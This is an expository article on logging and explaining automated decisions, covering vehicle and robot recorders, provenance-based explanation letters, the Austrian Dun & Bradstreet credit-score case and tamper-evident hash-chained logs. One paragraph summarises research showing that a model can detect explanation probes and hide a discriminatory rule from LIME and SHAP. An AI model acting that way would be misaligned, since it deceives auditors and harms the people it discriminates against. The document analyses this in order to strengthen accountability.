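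Every record ends with a checksum, a short value that software calculates from the record's contents. If a storage fault alters a digit, the contents and the checksum no longer match. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic method, which detects accidental damage but gives little protection against tampering, because anyone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum for it. (The details were unfinished. The draft calls for a 64-bit value, which takes 16 hexadecimal characters to write out, but gives the field only eight.)

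### An optional reason

The decC field is the most relevant to explanation. It holds a code for the robot's next action, such as turning left or stopping, and a text string giving the reason. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left to avoid an obstacle on its right, and the record contains the code 0020 and the words "obstacle detected".

The sensor readings in the record make this reason credible. Six of the robot's eight infrared sensors read 0.05, while the other two read 0.23 and 0.15, so something was probably near those two. But the robot's own control software writes the text, so the reason can be false, like the comment about irregular income in the loan log. A programmer might have attached the words "obstacle detected" to every left turn, including those the robot makes to follow a route.

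A manufacturer can leave out the decC field altogether, or store the code with an empty string instead of a reason. The manufacturer also decides what each code means, so an investigator needs the company's list to interpret a code such as 0020. The draft makes nearly every operational field optional, including sensor readings and motor positions. This is understandable, since a robot without a microphone can't record sound, but a record with little more than its size, its times and a checksum would meet the requirements. The robot's version number is optional too, although an investigator could hardly rerun the robot's software without it.

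In the design by Winfield and colleagues, data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. This conflicts with one use they propose, letting the robot answer when a user asks, "Why did you just do that?" To answer, the robot's control system would have to read its own recorder, which they acknowledge in a footnote would violate this rule. A separate program could read a copy of the records and answer the user without sending anything back to the control system, but the quality of its answer would still depend on what the optional reason field contained.

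The paper presents no real or staged accident in which investigators used the recorder. It argues that the recorder would help them by pointing to the experience of aviation and to the difficulty or impossibility of investigating without such data. Tempe supports the second point in general, but Uber's log was far more detailed than the minimum record the draft allows.

### The recorder in the UN driving rules

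The NTSB now says on its page *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* that its investigations underscore the need for data recording requirements. SAE, the engineering body that writes many vehicle standards, covers such recording in *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), which says that when no human is driving, the driving system "could be the only witness" of a collision. It recommends a minimum set of data and a common format for events that cross a set threshold.

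The United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that the rules require vehicles to carry a storage system that records safety-relevant data and makes it available for oversight.

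The June vote did not complete the legal process. The United Nations (2026) still called the text a draft when it notified the countries in the underlying treaty on 30 July. The text will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027, and it would then enter into force immediately. A country will not be bound when the rules enter into force if it has objected or given notice that it does not intend to apply them from that date.

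The recorder is called the Data Storage System for Automated Driving, or DSSAD. It collects data in two ways, according to the *DSSAD guidance document* entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. It stores a time-stamped entry when someone switches the driving system on or off, when the vehicle leaves the conditions the maker designed the system for, or when the system begins a fallback response. It also stores continuous data around a triggering event such as a collision, including the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors.

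In April 2026 the working group on recorders agreed to make camera images mandatory, from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A May proposal made the same change to a parallel set of global rules. Further amendments to the data recording specifications followed before the June vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), so a spring draft may differ from the final version.

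A seven-second recording would have covered the whole Tempe timeline. But the radar and lidar detected the pedestrian more than 5 seconds before impact, and she appears in Uber's video only about 2 seconds before. Camera images alone would have missed the period in which the software kept changing her label. Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (2026), a set of conference notes from the day after the vote, reports that the visual record will probably consist mainly of camera images because of data volume, and that experts still disagreed about the resolution investigators need.

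The working group approved definitions for "detected objects" in February 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). To repeat the Tempe analysis, an investigator would need the recorder to keep each object's label and predicted path as well as its position. From position data alone, the investigator could tell that the car had detected something and had not braked for it, but not whether the label, the prediction or the braking rule was at fault.

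No item in the guidance summary is a stated reason, but a reader can sometimes reasonably infer one from the sequence of events. For example, the log might show that heavy rain took the car outside its permitted conditions and that the car began a fallback response a moment later. An ordinary decision to keep driving leaves no such pair of entries. TRL, a British transport research company, writes in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* that the recorder's purpose is to reconstruct the system's behaviour and assess whether it followed the correct response protocols. Uber's car would have passed part of that test, since it held back the brakes for one second and then sounded the alert, as its designers intended.

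Access to the data may be the clearest improvement since 2018. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, investigators should be able to retrieve the data through an electronic interface that follows a publicly available standard. They would then rely less on the manufacturer to prepare a playback. The vehicle's display should also show when someone switched the driving system on or off, which could help a person who has to prove they were not driving.

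Data-protection rules limit access to the time stamps. A stricter rule, published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, covers ordinary event data recorders in cars and vans. It excludes the date, time and location of the event, and any information about the driver, from the required data. Such a recorder can show how hard a car braked before an impact, but investigators need other evidence to establish which crash the data came from.

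## Credit and school decisions explained from provenance records

Investigators can explain what vehicle and robot recorders capture, but a bank that turns down thousands of applicants cannot assign an investigator to each case. Some researchers have therefore tried to generate explanations from the decision log with software. The fullest engineering proposal is Explainability-by-Design, from researchers at King's College London and the University of Southampton. In *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022) set out the steps for adding explanation software to a decision system and try them on decisions about credit-card applications and school places.

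### The refused loan as a graph

The module works from a record in the format of PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's provenance standard. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, define its three building blocks. An entity is a thing with some fixed properties, such as a form or a credit score. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for what happened. Links run backwards, from a result to whatever it came from, so the refused loan from the first section looks like this:

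```
Refusal
└─ generated by: applying the lending rule
   │  (agent: lender's rule software; plan: revision 18)
   ├─ used: debt ratio, 45%
   │  └─ generated by: calculating the ratio
   │     │  (agent: ratio calculator 2.1)
   │     └─ used: application form, from the applicant
   └─ used: credit score, 612
      └─ generated by: scoring
         │  (agent: credit model 4.2)
         └─ used: credit-file figures, from the credit agency
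            └─ generated by: querying the credit file
               │  (agent: credit-file query 3.0)
               └─ used: application form, for the identity number
```

PROV would store the form once, with two links to it, so the record is a graph rather than a tree. In PROV, Revision 18 is a plan, a set of steps that an agent intended to carry out. The record therefore shows which rule the software was supposed to follow. Anyone who doubts that the software followed it has to recalculate the outcome from the ratio and the score.

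PROV also distinguishes using a thing from deriving something from it. Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. A derivation link means that the input affected the result, but the standard sets no test for this and leaves the judgement to whoever designs the record. In the loan graph, the credit model certainly used the number of late payments. An engineer who adds a derivation link from that number to the 612 is claiming that one affected the other, though nobody may have checked.

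### What the record has to allow

Huynh and colleagues would accept other formats, provided that the record makes it possible to do four things:

- describe the types of data involved, such as an application, an applicant or a decision;
- trace an outcome back to what influenced it;
- assign responsibility for an action or outcome to a person or a software system;
- describe each activity, when it took place and what it contributed to the outcome.

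The loan log comes fairly close to meeting these requirements. Its last column supports the tracing and its time column supports the timing, but it lists only software, not people, as responsible. The last requirement is the hardest to meet in full because the log does not show how much each credit-file figure contributed to the score.

### From a legal duty to a finished sentence

Work on an explanation begins long before anyone applies. *A Typology of Explanations for Explainability-by-Design* (Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues, 2022) assigns this work to a "legal engineer", a lawyer who works between an organisation's compliance staff and its programmers. The legal engineer lists the explanations that the organisation owes and classifies each along nine dimensions, including the source of the duty, the event that triggers the explanation, the intended reader, and whether the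 explanation is mandatory or only advisable.

One of the credit-card requirements, numbered cs-1b, comes from the rules on automated decisions in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's main data-protection law, of which the UK has its own version. The entry names the applicant as the reader and sets the minimum content: an explanation of the automated decision and the main data points used in making it. It also contains a model sentence, which tells the applicant that the bank used an automated scoring system, and that the system took account of the application and "a credit score produced by a credit referencing agency". (Such an agency keeps files on how people have repaid their debts.)

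An engineer then marks the parts of the sentence that vary from case to case, here the score and the agency. To make sure the record will contain them, the engineer draws provenance patterns, which are small pieces of graph with blanks in them. A pattern for this sentence would link score X to agency Y as its source. When the bank's software decides a case, it logs the values for X and Y.

The next piece is a query, which searches the graph. For cs-1b, it starts at the decision, follows the links back to a credit score, and retrieves the agency responsible for that score. The last piece is a sentence plan, a grammatical tree with fixed words and slots for the query's results. A small dictionary adapts the wording to the reader, so the applicant sees "your credit score" and a bank employee sees "the borrower's credit score". An ordinary language-generation program, without any learned model,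 turns the completed tree into English.

An auditor can trace the finished sentence back through each of these stages to the legal duty behind it. If the log is correct, the sentence is true. But someone who has just been refused a card would learn little from it, because it includes neither the score nor the level the bank required.

Other sentences in the set claim more, and one claims more than the log supports. Huynh and colleagues print the query and the plan behind a sentence of the form "Your credit score was impacted by your salary and a late payment". The query collects every credit record connected to the decision by any chain of derivation links, and the plan joins them with "and". Neither checks whether a record changed the score. In the invented loan, the same sentence would list the late payments, the age of the oldest account and the recent credit applications together, regardless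 of which of them mattered. "Impacted" also doesn't give the direction of the effect, and a good salary may well have raised the score. The sentence is plausible, and each item in it comes from the log, but nothing in the log shows that it is faithful. "Your credit score drew on a file that includes your salary and a late payment" would claim only what the record supports.

### Why the module does not use generative AI

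Huynh and colleagues considered using generative AI to write the explanations but decided against it. The explanations fulfil a legal duty, so they must be precise and not misleading, and generative models sometimes produce false or biased statements. Tsakalakis and colleagues avoid generative AI for a similar reason, and treat even the computed sentences as drafts to support the person responsible for explaining the decision.

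Fixed sentence plans cannot produce a reference to a missed payment that is absent from the log, and a lawyer can approve the wording once instead of checking every letter. But if the drafted wording is too strong, as "was impacted by" is, every applicant receives the same unsupported claim.

### A separate service with two interfaces

The explanation module runs as a separate service beside the decision system. The decision system sends data on each decision through a logging interface and later requests the sentences explaining a particular case through an explanation interface. The service stores the logged values but assembles the graph only when somebody needs it. If the law changes or a regulator also needs explanations, engineers can often add queries and sentence plans without changing the decision system.

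This separation means that the explanation can stop matching the program, because the decision system supplies the values but most of the links between them come from patterns that an engineer drew in advance. MYCIN avoided this problem by printing the same rules it executed. Suppose the bank changes its system so that it no longer consults the applicant's salary but still logs it. The patterns would still connect the salary to the decision, and so would the letters. Huynh and colleagues make the separation conditional on a complete and current description of the system's data flows. Maintaining that description is the same duty that Swartout expected programmers to neglect when they wrote explanations by hand.

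### The two tests

The credit-card test came from work with a credit reference agency, and the school test from work with a local education authority. Neither partner could share real personal data, so the researchers simulated both decision processes with fictitious applicants.

| | Credit cards | School places |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation requirements | 7 | 4 |
| Sentences | 34 | 12 |
| Provenance patterns | 11 | 7 |
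| Queries | 11 | 4 |
| Sentence plans | 22 | 11 |
| Estimated working days | 29.6 | 3.2 |
| Hours per sentence | 6.5 | 2 |

The credit-card figure includes some of the time spent building the service itself, so Huynh and colleagues regard the school figure as the better guide. They call two hours an upper bound, because the engineers had no graphical tools. That seems optimistic. The three engineers were among the paper's own authors and knew the method intimately, and a bank's programmers would start without that knowledge. The estimate also leaves out the legal analysis, the checking of the finished explanations and the work of connecting the service to a real decision system. The last of these could easily be the largest item, especially if the bank's software is old. (The researchers did not time the work directly. They estimated it from the dates of the first and last changes to the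 project files and the share of working time each engineer gave to the project.)

There is little evidence from readers. In a footnote, Huynh and colleagues report interviews and focus groups with eight people from the credit agency and four from a school admissions team, who were "overwhelmingly positive" about the usefulness of the explanations. Their view is relevant because they answer complaints, but no refused applicant or disappointed parent took part. The interviews also did not test whether readers could use an explanation to spot a wrong decision.

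The method probably suits school places better than credit decisions. More than a million UK parents apply for places each year. The decision letter names the school but gives little indication of why the child missed a preferred one, so many parents call the authority after the national offer day. The authority's software compares parents' preferences with each school's ranking criteria, so the log can record which criterion placed a child too low on the list. A sentence that reports this criterion gives the actual reason for the decision.

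In the credit-card case, the corresponding information is inside the scoring model, which the method does not try to examine. Huynh and colleagues suggest two ways to add to the record. A separate tool could estimate how much each input contributed to the score, and the graph could store the result, although such estimates can disagree. The system could also run altered versions of a case through the actual model and compare their records with the original, which would at least show what would have changed the outcome. Even if a bank knew the model's weights, it might not show them to the applicant. Tsakalakis and colleagues use the weights behind a rejected applicant's score as their example of an explanation restricted to internal use.

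### Questions the loan records could not answer

Two years earlier, the same group spent three months working with the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) on a loan example, described in *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2020). The researchers built a model that estimated the chance that a borrower would fail to repay. The system automatically approved a loan if the chance was at most 20% and refused it if the chance was above 50%. A simulated loan officer decided the cases in between.

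One of the published graphs doesn't record why a loan officer rejected an application that the model had recommended approving. The applicant had asked for 35,000 to consolidate debts, and the model had put the risk at 35%. For the officer's review, the graph gives the officer's staff number, the review policy for 2019, and the four items used: the application, the credit history, the credit score and the model's recommendation.

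In the module's sample answer to the applicant in a similar case, the officer's decision "was based on" those four items. The graph and the sentence would be the same whether the officer studied the file for twenty minutes or barely opened it. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how to tell from the record whether a person's involvement was meaningful. They make a similar point about data that goes into a model. The record shows only "syntactic usage", meaning that the model received the data, whether or not the data affected the output.

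They had identified thirteen types of explanation that borrowers or the lender might need, and the prototype supported eight. Three of the other five concerned fairness and bias, for which they found no agreed definitions. The remaining two concerned how the company chose its thresholds and how often it rechecked the system. People make those choices in meetings, so a log of a single loan will not contain them.

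### Following data between organisations

A lender's graph usually covers only the lender's own systems. In the invented loan, the credit agency supplied the figure of two late payments. If a phone company had reported one of them by mistake, the lender's log would still accurately record the figure the lender received, and a letter quoting that figure would match the log.

Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, propose continuing the record across such boundaries. An investigator could then follow the late payment back through the agency to the phone company. The record would also run forwards from a piece of data to the decisions that depended on it, so the agency could find the other lenders that had received the same mistake. Software could also use the record, for example to withhold data from a model if they come from a markedly different source than the model's training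 data.

The proposal depends on cooperation between organisations whose interests conflict. Each would keep its own part of the record in a form the others can read, and for long enough to allow an investigation. Singh and colleagues point out that these records are relevant to who is liable, which gives an organisation reason to keep records that will clear it and to distrust everyone else's. The phone company in the example has the least to gain from a complete record. The paper presents decision provenance as a direction for research and lists these difficulties as open problems, but doesn't test a system that overcomes them.

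### Recording the choices behind the system

Cobbe and colleagues extend the record to cover choices people made before the application arrived and what happened after the decision. They draw on English administrative law, under which courts mostly ask whether a public body followed a proper process, not whether it reached the right result. Public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, but a court can still ask whether the decision-maker considered something irrelevant. For an automated system, the court could check this against the chosen inputs and training data without understanding how the model works. This makes the approach useful for a closed scoring model, where a faithful explanation of the score may be unavailable.

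| Stage | Records that Cobbe and colleagues suggest | A question about the loan they might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Aims, impact assessments, supplier contracts | Can the lender make the model's supplier answer questions? |
| Model building | Sources of data, stand-in measures, methods tried and dropped, test results | Did the training data include people like this applicant? |
| Decision-making | Inputs and outputs, manual data entry, what staff saw, what followed | Did an employee retype the debt payments? |
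| Investigation | Audits, findings, what the organisation disclosed and to whom | Had an audit already found this fault? |

Supplier contracts can determine whether an explanation of a decision is available at all. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the outside company that owned the system claimed intellectual property in it.

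The UK regulator gives similar advice. ICO's *Documentation*, as it stood in April 2024, suggests recording which alternative specifications an organisation considered and why it rejected them, who is responsible for explanations, and how each version of a model differs from the last. The lender could use the record of version changes to tell an applicant why model 4.2 might have reached a different result from 4.1. The guidance also recommends an audit trail of the explanations themselves, including who received them. An auditor could then compare the letters with the logs to find out whether a standard sentence has been misleading people. Not every organisation has to keep all of this under the guidance, which says that a system recommending films needs less detail than one used in recruitment.

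### Recording what actually occurs

Software can fairly easily record what actually happened, as Cobbe and colleagues demand. Five step records take up very little space, and the lender can write the commissioning and model-building records once and use them for every decision made with that version of the model. Raw inputs such as sensor data or scanned documents take up far more space, but the rerun after the Tempe crash depended on this kind of data.

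Requiring step-by-step logs is much more intrusive when people make the decisions. To tell a careful review from a glance, the lender would have to log which documents the officer opened and for how long, which amounts to close surveillance of staff. A comment box would be less intrusive and cheaper, but it would record only a stated reason, which an officer could write after deciding on other grounds.

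Cobbe and colleagues ask for information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will need it, rather than a record of everything. This is sensible, but someone has to predict what those people will ask. In the credit-card and school tests, the engineers knew every sentence they had to produce, yet they still went back thirteen times to revise patterns, queries or plans, in some cases because the graph lacked the data they needed. They could correct the pattern and run the simulation again, but a real lender that finds such a gap cannot fill it for the applicants it has already refused.

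Cobbe and colleagues warn that an incomplete record may also mislead investigators about where a fault lies. If a lender logs its model in great detail but doesn't log its data entry, investigators will tend to find problems with the model.

Information overload is easier to reduce than cost or privacy risk. A query can pull two facts out of a very large graph, so an applicant need never see the rest. The privacy risk remains because anyone who breaks into the store, or any authority that demands access to it, gets the whole record. Encryption, access controls and a log of who has viewed the records reduce that risk. Deleting old records does too, but an applicant who asks about an old refusal may then get an explanation written without the deleted records.

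## The Austrian credit-score case and explanations that do not match the decision

People who receive an explanation written after a refusal usually have nothing to check it against. In one Austrian case, a court noticed that the explanation plainly contradicted the refusal. A mobile operator had refused a customer, whom the courts call CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). When CK asked how D&B had assessed her, the information she received described her as a very good credit risk.

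### A good score and a refusal

CK relied on two articles of the GDPR. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions, for example when a contract requires such a decision or the person has explicitly consented. In those cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

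D&B supplied the score and the operator made the refusal, so it was unclear whether D&B had made a decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, settled this in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it when deciding about a contract.

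Austria's data protection authority had already ordered D&B to explain its assessment of CK, and D&B had gone to court, citing trade secrets. In October 2019 a federal court found that D&B had infringed CK's rights because it had told her little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The ruling was final, but D&B gave CK no further information. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that D&B had already done enough, so CK took the city to Vienna's administrative court.

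The CJEU's judgment in CK's case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), gives no figure for the score. It records only that the information sent to CK, including the score, showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling led to her being regarded as unable to pay even €10 a month. Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the Vienna court's order referring the case to the CJEU, calls this an obvious contradiction and concludes that D&B's information was very probably untrue.

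The Vienna court inferred this from the refusal, but the mismatch could have had more than one cause. D&B may have calculated one profile for the operator and sent CK a different one. Or the operator may have set an unusually strict threshold, and the good score was genuine. The CJEU treated the discrepancy as not yet established. If D&B had withheld the profile it made for the operator, CK could demand access to it. If the two results differed, D&B had to explain how it had reached the one it made for the operator. A record linking the operator's refusal to the score it received would have quickly shown what had happened.

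### What it would take to check the account

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what D&B had to disclose. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data D&B had used, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value D&B had assigned to CK for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band.

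With these, CK could put her own data into the formula and see whether it produced her score. This check would expose a careless error, but many false formulas also produce the right total for one person. If a score of 500 is the sum of 200 points for age and 300 for address, a company could report 300 for age and 200 for address, and the total would still be 500.

The expert therefore also wanted D&B to supply at least 25 comparable cases from the same period, according to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), the opinion the CJEU's adviser wrote before the judgment. A formula invented to fit CK would be unlikely to fit 25 other people. But the cases would not have been anonymised, so CK would have seen other people's personal data. The Vienna court asked whether D&B could show the cases only to a court or authority.

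### What the Court of Justice required

On 27 February 2025 the CJEU ruled that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let her understand which of her data D&B used. D&B could not use the calculation's complexity as a reason to refuse. Because of the words "actually applied", the explanation must by law match the calculation D&B made, so a description of how it normally calculates scores would fall short if it had calculated hers differently.

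The CJEU also held that a company does not meet this duty merely by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A lender that sent the applicant the five step records of the invented loan would probably fail this test. It would have to write a short letter about the debt ratio and the required score, and keep the log as evidence that the letter is true. Richard de la Tour would let a company disclose its algorithm voluntarily, as long as it also sends an explanation the person can understand.

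The Vienna court asked whether the information must be detailed enough for CK to check its accuracy. Richard de la Tour thought so, and wanted people to be able to verify a "consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The CJEU's formal answer omits this condition. CK can demand a true account, but the ruling does not clearly entitle her to the information she would need to check it.

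If a company believes that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk. This procedure may offer the best chance of a real check, since an authority that holds the formula and the comparison cases can recalculate the scores. But the ruling asks the authority only to weigh the competing interests, so it may never do the recalculation. (Cryptographic methods can also prove that a company applied a fixed rule without revealing the rule.)

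### What followed in Austria

Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority told credit agencies in a circular to expect a high standard (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). A general description of their methods would probably not be enough, and each answer had to address the individual case. The authority also reminded them that it could impose fines.

The Datenschutzbehörde then applied the ruling in October 2025, ordering a credit agency to tell a complainant which data and statistical principles it had used, what each input meant for the result, and how the score might affect future contracts. The order was not yet final when the Datenschutzbehörde described it in its annual report. An Austrian court also ruled against an agency that had denied making automated decisions, according to *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, an article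 in the trade publication PPC Land.

In September 2025 the authority went beyond explanation. It prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on a complainant's scores for use in automated decisions unless the complainant consented, as datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports. Even a perfectly faithful account of the score would not have made that processing lawful. (The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation of certain decisions.)

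Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a decision of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court from 11 June, limits who can use the right to an explanation. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019. The company could automatically refuse to let customers with low scores pay by invoice or in instalments. The data protection authority ordered the credit agency to explain the logic behind the score, and a lower court dismissed the agency's appeal because the score could have led to such a refusal. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling, holding that the right requires a concrete automated decision that significantly affected the person. The lower court had not established that such a decision was made.

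The credit agency's log can show that the seller requested a score, but only the seller's log can show what the seller did with it. If the seller kept no log, the man may be unable to get an explanation of a score that counted against him.

According to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*, the court ruled on the same day that general economic statistics used in calculating a score are not personal data, so people cannot obtain them under the general right to see their own data. The court left open whether an agency has to disclose them as part of the logic behind a score.

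### What would have changed the outcome

The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell people to what extent different data would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018) had proposed this kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have altered the outcome if everything else had stayed the same. The company can find one by testing altered cases, so it does not have to disclose the model or even understand it.

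They describe the search as a minimisation:

$$\min_{x'} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

$x$ is the applicant's real data, $x'$ is an altered version, $f(x')$ is the system's output for that version, and $y'$ is the output the applicant wanted. The first term penalises altered versions whose output differs from $y'$, and the search raises $\lambda$ until the match is close enough. The second term, $d$, measures how far $x'$ is from $x$. It divides the change in each input by how much people in a reference group typically differ on that input, then adds up the results.

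In the invented loan, the minimum score is 600 at debt ratios of up to 40%, so the applicant's 612 would have been enough at that ratio. Lowering the monthly debt payments of 1,350 by 150, or raising the income of 3,000 by 375, would bring the ratio to 40%. Suppose applicants typically differ by 1,000 in income and 500 in debt payments. Dividing each change by the typical difference gives a distance of 150/500 = 0.3 for debt and 375/1,000 = 0.375 for income, so the lender would advise the applicant to reduce the debts. If applicants typically differed by only 300 in debt payments, the debt distance would be 0.5 and the letter would mention income instead. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, which makes this choice matter less.

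According to the log, debt payments of 1,200 would have changed the outcome, assuming the score stayed at 612. Entering a different debt figure on the form would not have changed the score, because model 4.2 doesn't use debt payments.

The letter's explanation may be wrong for an applicant who acts on it. People usually cut monthly payments by replacing an old loan with a longer one, which means applying for credit. The applicant's file would then show five recent applications instead of four. If the fifth lowers the score by 13 points or more, the applicant returns with a ratio of 40% and a score below 600, and the lender refuses again. Closing the oldest account could also lower the score. The lender could avoid misleading the applicant by writing "with debt payments of 1,200 and a credit score of at least 600", or by rerunning the model on the complete changed case.

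### Why a false account is hard to detect

CK had grounds for suspicion only because D&B's account did not fit the refusal. If D&B had sent her a low score and written that age and address counted equally, when in fact address had decided almost everything, the account would have fitted. CK could not rerun D&B's model with another address, and she had no one else's score to compare with her own.

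A company that has the model and wants to explain a score still has to choose a method. Feature-attribution methods give each input a share of the result. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, varies the inputs around one case and fits a simple model to the outputs. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the effect of each. The SHAP shares add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score of a reference group that the company chooses.

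A model much simpler than 4.2 shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose each late payment subtracts 20 points and each recent credit application subtracts 10. The loan applicant has two late payments and four recent applications. For a model that adds up points, SHAP multiplies the points for each factor by the difference between the applicant's number and the group's average.

| Reference group | Average late payments | Average recent applications | Share of late payments | Share of recent applications |
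|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.5 | 3 | −30 | −10 |
| Applicants with a short credit history | 1.5 | 1 | −10 | −30 |

Both rows are correct, but a letter based on the first would cite the late payments as the reason, and a letter based on the second would cite the applications. The applicant sees only one letter, and a lender that wants to avoid an argument about whether a late payment was reported by mistake has a reason to base it on the second row.

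Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that most people who request an explanation want to challenge a decision that the company wants to uphold. Different methods and settings give conflicting explanations of a complex model, and there is no agreed standard for judging which is right, so the company can choose the explanation that suits it. An outsider would struggle to prove that the choice was wrong. They conclude that post-hoc explanation methods cannot deliver the transparency the law is meant to provide.

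This conclusion is convincing for a learned score but less so for the lending rule in step 5, because an auditor can compare a letter directly with revision 18. A regulator could also prescribe the method and the reference group. That would stop companies from picking a convenient explanation, though the prescribed method might still describe some models badly.

A company can also build its system to deceive the explanation method, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. LIME and SHAP explain a model by testing it on artificial cases, which often look different from real ones. The researchers trained a detector to distinguish the two. Their system then applied a discriminatory rule, based on an attribute such as race, to real people and a harmless rule to artificial cases. The explanations often pointed to the harmless input, and LIME was easier to fool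 than SHAP. Logs of real decisions give an auditor some protection against this, because the discrimination has to appear in those decisions to have any effect.

### Reasons given after the decision

Courts dealt with self-serving explanations long before companies used scoring models. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the US Supreme Court reviewed an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that stopped a utility company's managers from benefiting from shares they had bought while the company was being reorganised. The SEC had relied on principles it believed earlier court decisions had established, but the Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the order. The SEC defended the order in court on other grounds, drawn from its own expertise. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether these were good enough, because the SEC had not relied on them when it issued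 the order.

The SEC reconsidered the case, reached the same result for new reasons, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947, so the managers gained only a properly reasoned decision.

The English Court of Appeal took a similar view in *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996). The council had refused to house a man who had left Greece with his family and said that relatives had harassed them there. The council wrote that it was not satisfied about the harassment. After he challenged the refusal, a council officer said in sworn evidence that the family could reasonably have stayed even if his account was true. The court did not let the council replace its original reason with this new one. Officials may clarify what they wrote or correct a slip such as a missing word, but courts should be very cautious about evidence that contradicts the original reasons.

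These rules apply to public bodies, so they would not have helped CK against D&B, but they do show how a log can help. If the lender in the invented loan example later claimed that it had refused the applicant because of irregular income, its record from 10:14:05 would contradict that claim, provided that nobody could have altered the record since. The log works well for checking the stated reason at step 5 because the rule applied there is the actual reason for the decision.

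The log records no reason for step 4 that the lender could be held to, so any explanation of the 612 score is written afterwards. The courts' distrust of such explanations applies only partly here, because an official's memory and motives can change after a challenge, while a stored copy of model 4.2 will give the same result on the same test a year later. However, the lender could run several tests after the complaint and report the most convenient one. It could rule this out by fixing the attribution method and the reference group in advance and logging the resulting shares with every score. An applicant would then know that the lender had not chosen the explanation to win the dispute, although the method might still misdescribe the model.

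## Cryptographic proof that a decision followed a fixed rule

A log entry can disprove a lender's later account of a decision only if the lender could not have changed the entry. Usually it could, because it owns the log, the rule and the model. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes systems designed for decision-makers who may have reason to misreport what they did. These systems should let outsiders confirm that an organisation fixed its rule before it knew who would apply and then used that rule for everyone, even if the rule and the personal data stay secret. A hash chain is a simpler tool, but it protects only the log.

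### A chain of fingerprints

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good function such as SHA-256 nobody knows how to find two files that share one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the new record and the previous fingerprint:

$$h_i = H(\text{record}_i, h_{i-1})$$

In a toy example, each record contains only a credit score. To compute a record's fingerprint, the lender multiplies the score by 7, adds 3 times the previous fingerprint (0 for the first record), and keeps the last three digits. The lender requires a minimum score of 640 but mistakenly refuses the second applicant, who scored 655. It later changes that score to 635 to hide the error.

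| Record | Original fingerprint | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1: score 612, refused | 284 | 284 |
| 2: score 655, refused | 437 | 297 |
| 3: score 690, approved | 141 | 721 |

The original second fingerprint is 437, the last three digits of 7 × 655 + 3 × 284 = 5,437. If the lender changes only the score, anyone who recalculates the fingerprint gets 297 instead of the logged 437. If the lender also overwrites the 437, the third record's fingerprint, 141, no longer matches, because it was calculated from 437.

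The lender can then replace 141 with 721, which makes the whole chain consistent again. This is quick even for a long log. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) reports about 192 microseconds per SHA-256 fingerprint, so rebuilding a chain of a million records would take just over three minutes.

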